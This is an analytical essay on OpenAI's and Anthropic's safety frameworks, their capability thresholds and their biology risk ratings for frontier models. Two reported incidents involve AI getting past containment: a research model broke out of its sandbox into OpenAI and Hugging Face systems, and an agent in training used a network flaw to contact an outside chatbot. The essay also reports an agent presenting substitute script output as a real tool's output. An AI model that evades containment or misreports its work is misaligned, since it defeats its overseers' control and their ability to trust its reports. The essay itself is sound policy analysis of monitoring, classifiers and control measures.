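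The group judges all the evidence together, including how good the tests were. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the group may conclude on that basis alone that it is not High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, confirms that high scores alone do not establish that a model is High.

Version 2 of the framework lists no verdict between crossed and not crossed, but OpenAI has in effect added one by sometimes treating a model as High because it cannot rule out the ability, as it did with GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the companion document, OpenAI has done this even without direct evidence that a model had reached the threshold. A news report that OpenAI "rated a model High" may therefore mean either that the company found the ability or that it could not rule it out.

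For a model at High or above, the staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, give evidence that the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. It does not need all of these arguments for every route to harm. For example, a model that only vetted researchers can use might refuse fewer requests than a public one and still pass.

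The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, so the board is the only real check inside the company if leadership wants to go ahead.

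Outside checks are weaker in Version 2 than in the 2023 version. Under the 2023 version, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations, at intervals set by the advisory group or on request. Version 2 provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The 2023 version also assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests and send monthly reports to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 does not mention monthly reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

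### What "sufficiently minimize" commits OpenAI to

OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that version 2 is clearly better than the previous version and has a more sensible structure. But he objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

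Version 2 does not specify whether safeguards pass or fail if testers trying to extract weapons advice succeed once in every hundred attempts, or once in every ten thousand. The advisory group could judge the safeguards sufficient at both rates, or at neither, and still be following the framework.

OpenAI presented the update as having "stronger requirements" on this point, and the best reply to Stein-Perlman draws on the procedure for choosing safeguards. For each safeguard, OpenAI has to identify a measure of how well it works and a level it should reach. An appendix suggests possible measures, including how much effort testers need for each successful attack, how reliably a monitor catches harmful requests, and how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals). OpenAI's earlier method was to rerun the capability tests on the model with safeguards on,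 which it calls "flawed". OpenAI also has a good reason not to put a single number in the framework, because a failure rate that would be tolerable with a hundred vetted biologists might be reckless with hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

The reply shows that OpenAI intends to measure its safeguards. It doesn't answer the objection about commitment, because OpenAI itself sets the required level for each release and describes the appendix as illustrative. An outsider can argue that a particular decision was unwise, but would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

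Stein-Perlman's criticism applies even more strongly to Critical. Version 2 contains no safeguards standard for that level and only instructs OpenAI to halt development until it has specified one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But on 1 September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical under the existing framework, in a post that also set out the required safeguards. It released the model with stronger protections two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

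Rules are set in advance so that a company writes them before it has a finished model it wants to sell, but OpenAI published the requirements for Critical, its highest rating, together with its finding that a model needed them. OpenAI had stated an expectation about the update, not a promise, and version 2 does not require it to publish the Critical standard in the framework itself.

### When a rival releases first

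Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards in a capability area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

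The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the harm one more model adds when others are already available. If anyone can download a rival's model and use it to plan an attack, strict limits on an equally capable OpenAI model prevent few attacks but stop defenders and researchers from using it. In the formula of Anterola and colleagues, the expected harm without OpenAI's model is already high, so the model adds little.

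The argument is weaker if the models are not interchangeable. OpenAI's might be easier to use, more reliable over long tasks or better at explaining mistakes to a novice, and each of these adds uplift even when test scores are similar. OpenAI would also be deciding for itself whether the clause applies, while under commercial pressure. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would in effect set the minimum safeguards for all of them. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival slows a decline in safeguards, but any margin, however small, would satisfy it.

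The clause does not affect the ratings. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot make the next model look harmless. This also avoids the problem with comparing each model to its predecessors, which is that the increase in risk always looks small.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. Version 2 does not separately require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

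### From company policy to legal duty

The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. It serves as the company's frontier AI framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53). It is also the public summary of the company's safety framework for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the binding AI Act. CIO Dive summarises the difference between the two regimes as public disclosure of risk management in California and technical documentation for officials to review in the EU.

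| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Scale | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Areas | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

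In cybersecurity and biology, Tier 2 largely repeats the wording of High, and Tier 3 largely repeats that of Critical. The new document adds examples, which are the best guide to where OpenAI thinks High begins. A model can give step-by-step laboratory guidance with specific parameters, and troubleshoot common failures without being asked, and still be in Tier 1. It reaches Tier 2 when its help resembles talking to an expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find, and leads to successful troubleshooting. In cybersecurity, Tier 2 involves substantial uplift to small organisations, and the examples include long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones.

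OpenAI wrote its thresholds with thousands of deaths in mind but now uses them to manage a legal risk that begins at about 50 deaths. A chemist might kill 60 people by using a model to make a known poison more efficiently, and the model would not need to be in Tier 2 for that, because the threshold concerns novices. The tiers alone would not catch such a case, but OpenAI's assessment of remaining risk might, because OpenAI says it also considers the scale and probability of harm.

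Under the legal framework, OpenAI must assess the framework itself at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. It must report certain safety incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines. It documents its risk assessment for each covered model in a report, called a Transparency Report in California and a Model Report in the EU. For its most capable models in the EU, it checks every six months whether that report needs updating. If it finds it has departed from the EU code, it must draw up and carry out a plan to correct the departure.

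California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish for it. OpenAI's new document includes the thresholds and a commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It omits the rival-release clause and the instruction to halt development at Critical. That instruction, OpenAI's most drastic commitment, therefore remains only company policy.

### The promised rewrite

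On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had not published a new version by early December.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed the first warning signs about Astra and an incident in July. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had warned of a similar danger in version 2, saying that a model skilled at hacking could get past sandboxes and monitoring. But version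 2 requires misalignment safeguards for a High model only before large-scale internal use, and this model was still being tested.

The revision is meant to close that gap by joining up the safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI has already changed much of its practice. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

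In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it aspired to turn this documentation into a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

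OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is the latest account of the new approach. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's code, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on classifiers.

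日本時事新聞 also reports a case that tested the new controls. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds once someone decides to give the order.

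## Claude Opus 4: safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic could no longer show through testing that the model was safe without these protections. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, that was sufficient reason to apply them, even though the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. In the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described the launch as the policy's first real test.

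### The threshold and the rule for doubtful cases

Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that it covered models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

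Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 14 May 2025, allowed the company to release a model in two cases. In the first, the model was far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice. In the second, it had passed a threshold, and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. Opus 4 did not clearly fit either case. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must also upgrade to ASL-3 if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, and it had not determined this for Opus 4. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if later tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

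When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it decided that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but warned that its next models might. It then began work on those protections in advance, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### What ASL-3 required

The deployment measures are narrowly aimed at preventing extended help with a whole weapons project, beyond what people could do without language models. They are not meant to stop someone extracting a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and especially about those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

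The main defence is a set of classifiers that block a narrow class of CBRN content in real time. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. It also uses slower, more powerful classifiers to detect jailbreaks afterwards, and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks through a bug bounty. Anthropic can then generate variants of a new jailbreak and retrain the classifiers on them. It exempts some vetted users from the blocking.

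Anthropic listed more than 100 controls to protect the weights. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a hypothetical case where a model took up one terabyte and outgoing traffic was limited to one megabyte per second, copying the model would take about eleven and a half days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its version of this limit preliminary.

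### What the tests found

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a controlled trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

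The control group scored 25% on average and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In its threat modelling, Anthropic treated a fivefold gain as a significant additional risk. People who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times the control group's average, and Anthropic released that model under ASL-2.

A ratio of 2.5 is less reassuring than it seems, because the trial could hardly have reached the worrying level of five. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only four. The groups were also tiny. Each average had a margin of error of about 13 points, and errors of that size in opposite directions would put the true ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. However, a good plan is a long way from a weapon, and nobody in the trial had to do any laboratory work.

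Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, also had mixed results. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that the experts saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the path to a bioweapon. But both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic then had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. It tested whether the model could help with novel threats, and the results were much clearer. Anthropic reported in the system card that Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference well within the margin of error. When the testers took the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. They preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was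 right. The average is a fair measure for questions that are hard to verify, but it would understate the danger for any question whose answer an attacker could check.

In six computational biology tasks, models had to analyse and design pathogen sequences with specialised software. On four of the six, they scored clearly below the level at which Anthropic could no longer rule out a danger. Some of the high scores on the other two came from models finding or remembering published answers, rather than from the ability the test was meant to measure. A biosecurity expert also spent two days questioning helpful-only versions of the model and found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7.

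The evidence against ASL-4 was fairly good, but the evidence on ASL-3 was ambiguous. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying it acted because the model's knowledge of CBRN subjects had continued to improve. Anthropic later said that because test scores had improved, it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

### Acting on doubt, and what it costs

The argument for acting before the evidence is in can be put as a rough inequality. It is worth switching safeguards on if

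$$p \times D > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model really is over the threshold, $D$ the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and $C$ what the safeguards cost. If $D$ is a hundred times $C$, precaution pays whenever $p$ is above 1%. For biological weapons $D$ is enormous, so a developer that waited for proof would be waiting far too long. Early activation also let Anthropic practise running the safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

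Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments understate the danger and create a false sense of security because they put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Making explosives doesn't involve keeping organisms alive, so the case supports their argument better for chemistry than for biology, but it shows that a determined amateur can get further than experts expect.

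The weak point of the argument is $C$, which is easy to underestimate. Dangerous requests are very rare, so most of what even an accurate classifier blocks is legitimate work. If one request in a million is dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it will block about a thousand harmless requests for every dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that the classifiers might occasionally affect legitimate queries, and it kept their target narrow partly for this reason.

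The safeguards became a greater burden on users as the models advanced. In 2026 Anthropic began releasing its strongest model in two configurations, Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Fable 5's biology filter passed blocked questions to an older model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the models' system card, Mowshowitz called the range of questions it blocked "sometimes comically" broad. In August Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks did little for safety.

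The remaining blocks are harder to remove. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier might see only a question about how a toxin works. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors know how to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a user's plausible explanation is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

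### How the policy changed

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy many times since September 2023. The changes covered here, taken from Anthropic's (2026) log, are those most relevant to biology or to how firmly the policy binds the company.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The interval between rounds of tests went from three months to six | Rushed tests draw out less of a model's ability |
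| 2.1, March 2025 | A new CBRN threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Described only as a minor revision |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | To keep what worked and make decisions more transparent |
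| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review of Risk Reports | None given in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A reworded threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat of concern more closely |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, according to its cover, and appears to be the current version.

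Critics say that Anthropic has loosened its commitments as its models have come closer to triggering them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the day of the Opus 4 launch, made this case early. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3, but it later dropped the promise. By the launch, version 2.1 of its policy had given it a higher CBRN threshold to test against, but a standard also has to specify the safeguards.

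The timing of the change to insider security is harder to defend. Eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Earlier versions of the standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new exclusion covers all sophisticated insiders, who may be among the people most likely to get hold of the weights. Perhaps no company could have stopped them in 2025, in which case Anthropic changed the standard to one it could meet.

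Anthropic's broader defence is that its early policy called for more precision than the science could deliver. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying, when it rewrote the policy in 2026, that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* adds that biology was particularly difficult. Opus 4 supports this argument. A rule that requires stronger safeguards whenever a company cannot exclude a danger works once or twice, but as models outgrow the tests, the company can exclude fewer dangers and would eventually have to give every model the top level of protection.

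The 2026 rewrite also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is the most serious loosening, because some protections now depend on other companies or governments acting too. It affects biology less than other areas. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists ASL-3 protections among the measures that Anthropic promises at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, so the commitment survived for the danger that prompted the Opus 4 decision. Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it, but any company may do that, and the clarification adds no obligation.

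### The two thresholds of 2026

The current policy has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Neither covers radiological or nuclear weapons. CB-1 otherwise keeps most of the 2025 wording, but according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, it now specifies weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams trying to develop new weapons.

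The doubt of 2025 about CB-1 has largely gone. According to the same notes, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, had "likely" crossed the threshold. By September 2026, about 16 months after switching on the safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic simply judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model had CB-1 capabilities.

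Anthropic changed CB-2, now the disputed threshold, in May 2026, before it released Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

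I doubt Mythos 5 could have stayed below the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic has a substantive reason for the new wording. It believes a shortage of rare experts holds back novel weapons, so the important question is whether a model can replace those experts. Under the old wording, a model could reach the threshold by being very good at literature searches, since any good research assistant saves a well-funded laboratory time. Anthropic's account of the threat seems right to me, but a company that rewrites a threshold just before a model would have crossed it should expect people to doubt its reasons.

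According to GovAI, the unconditional commitment at both thresholds is at least ASL-3, which these models already had, so the practical stakes were smaller than they look.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic bases its CB-2 judgements mainly on people working with the model. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, reports that more than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's uplift at a median of 2 out of 4. They found that it saves meaningful time but does not reliably produce new insights. In a separate trial, participants used the model to write virology protocols, but none produced a complete one. Graders found an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5.

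Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but thought the evidence was limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. On an RNA sequence design task, human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders early access to test other risks.

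Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again found that the model did not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours for one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

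That is a big gain in speed, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and mislabelled small variations on existing work as new ideas. These are failures of the judgement that Anthropic would expect a rare expert to supply, so the results fit its conclusion.

Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The first objection is stronger. If Anthropic published a feasibility score beforehand as an indicative threshold, readers could at least see how far below it a model scored.

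Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between the two configurations. Anyone can use Fable, with its biology safeguards on, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

### The traffic the classifiers missed

The Risk Reports introduced in 2026 assess all of Anthropic's models and how well the safeguards work in practice. The August report disclosed a gap in the protections that Anthropic had announced with Opus 4. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was alerted.

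Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled people that CB-1 is about. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

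Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it raised its February 2026 risk assessment from very low to low because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms. It also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

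Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The biological cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable or Mythos.

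## OpenAI's biology ratings, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra

Two months after Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

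OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November 2026. Between the two ratings, its models began to outscore most experts on written questions about laboratory work. It is still unclear how much that ability helps someone carry out the work.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI argued that several improvements, each of which might look minor, could together push a model over the High threshold. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was slightly better. A developer that only asks whether a model is much better than the last one may never notice when a model crosses the threshold.

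ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. It was no better than its predecessors at virology troubleshooting. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it beat a strong individual expert but not the combined answers of a group.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected the largest gains among graduate students and among researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person.

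SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the agent performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, except on tasks that required searching and combining many sources, where it did better. Of ten literature-heavy questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. The agent was less reliable with specialist software. When it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

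OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers only novices, but the experts expected other people to gain the most. OpenAI had anticipated this and included in its threat model a second route to harm, in which the model helps experts create known threats. The company put safeguards against that route in place before launch too, so its protections cover more than its rating does.

Those safeguards sort biological content into three classes. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the first, which is anything to do with making weapons. The second, high-risk dual-use biology, covers real help with designing, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. The model was meant to give only general answers to these requests, without actionable detail. The third class is ordinary scientific questions, which it could answer freely.

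Two automated monitors back up this training. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model sorts answers into classes. When biologists with relevant doctorates tried to extract forbidden help, the model's training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time. On a separate set of difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the harmful content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. If the two layers failed independently, roughly 2% of such attempts would get past both. The true figure could be higher, because a disguised request that gets past one layer may well get past the other. OpenAI also bans accounts and has people review suspicious conversations, because it expects an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months.

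### The tests behind a High rating

By 2026, OpenAI no longer reserved the High rating for the strongest model in a family. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the most detailed account of how OpenAI reaches the rating. OpenAI assumes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It therefore runs four written tests of these skills, alongside red-teaming and outside testing. The refusal-adjusted score counts each refusal as a correct answer.

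| Test | What the model has to do | Unadjusted score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Select every true statement about a laboratory problem, and no false one | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | Explain how to fix a glaring error in a published protocol | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Choose one of four answers on know-how that is rarely written down | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
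| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Find and correct a subtle error in an unpublished protocol | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

All four thresholds are based on the scores of experts who answered the questions. The virology questions are from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which 36 virologists recruited by SecureBio averaged 22.1%. A virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. A question has up to ten statements, so there can be as many as 1,024 possible answers, and only one earns credit.

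Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took ProtocolQA, and OpenAI puts their 80th percentile at 54%. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI had called the same 54% the experts' consensus score, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its threshold depends on how two or three of them happened to score.

The threshold for tacit knowledge is stricter. OpenAI set it at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group usually beats its individual members because their mistakes differ. In 2025 OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert on this test at 63%. If it had used that expert's score as the threshold, in line with the other three tests, Astra would have just reached it even with every refusal counted as wrong.

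Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. In the summary at the start of the assessment, OpenAI states that Astra reached the High level and leaves out this doubt. By then, Anthropic had stopped hedging and judged that its own latest model had the equivalent capability.

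Astra's failure on ProtocolQA is odd. It scored lower there than on TroubleshootingBench, even though ProtocolQA's protocols are well known and their errors are more obvious. A claim that models now troubleshoot better than experts therefore depends on which test is used.

OpenAI may retire the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks they are saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise. This doesn't undermine Astra's High rating, since Astra has already passed both tests, but a saturated test can't measure how much more capable the next model is.

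### What to do with refusals

Refusals matter most on the tacit-knowledge test. A score of 63.33% on 60 questions corresponds to 38 correct answers, and 90% corresponds to 54. The difference is 16 questions that Astra refused or answered only in part. With $c$ correct answers, $r$ refusals and $n$ questions, there are three ways to calculate a score:

$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{38}{60} = 63\% \qquad \frac{c+r}{n} = \frac{54}{60} = 90\% \qquad \frac{c}{n-r} = \frac{38}{44} = 86\%$$

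The first method counts every refused question as wrong, and the second counts every one as correct. The third leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the 80% threshold, so it would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. At its success rate on the other questions, it would have answered about 14 correctly. The pass is therefore fairly safe, unless the refused questions were much harder than the others, which is possible because the most sensitive questions may also be the most specialised.

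On the other three tests, all three methods lead to the same verdict. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, value developers' reports partly because they let outsiders review the methods, as anyone can do here from published figures.

OpenAI chose an adjustment that gives an upper bound, which is sensible for a safety decision but misleading for comparisons over time. The adjustment counts each refusal as a correct answer, and Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so better safety training can look like greater ability. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to this effect. A helpful-only model would avoid the problem, and OpenAI used one for these tests in 2025. For Astra, it used one on the tests for the Critical rating.

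### Predicting what a biological change will do

The Critical rating concerns novel threats and fully automated engineering. OpenAI thinks the obstacles at this level include coming up with ideas and designing a new pathogen. Its four main tests cover only design, and they use harmless stand-ins.

| Test | What the model predicts | Best Astra score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
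| SHP2 | How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which pairings of viral and animal proteins allow entry into a cell | 0.45 | 0.75 |
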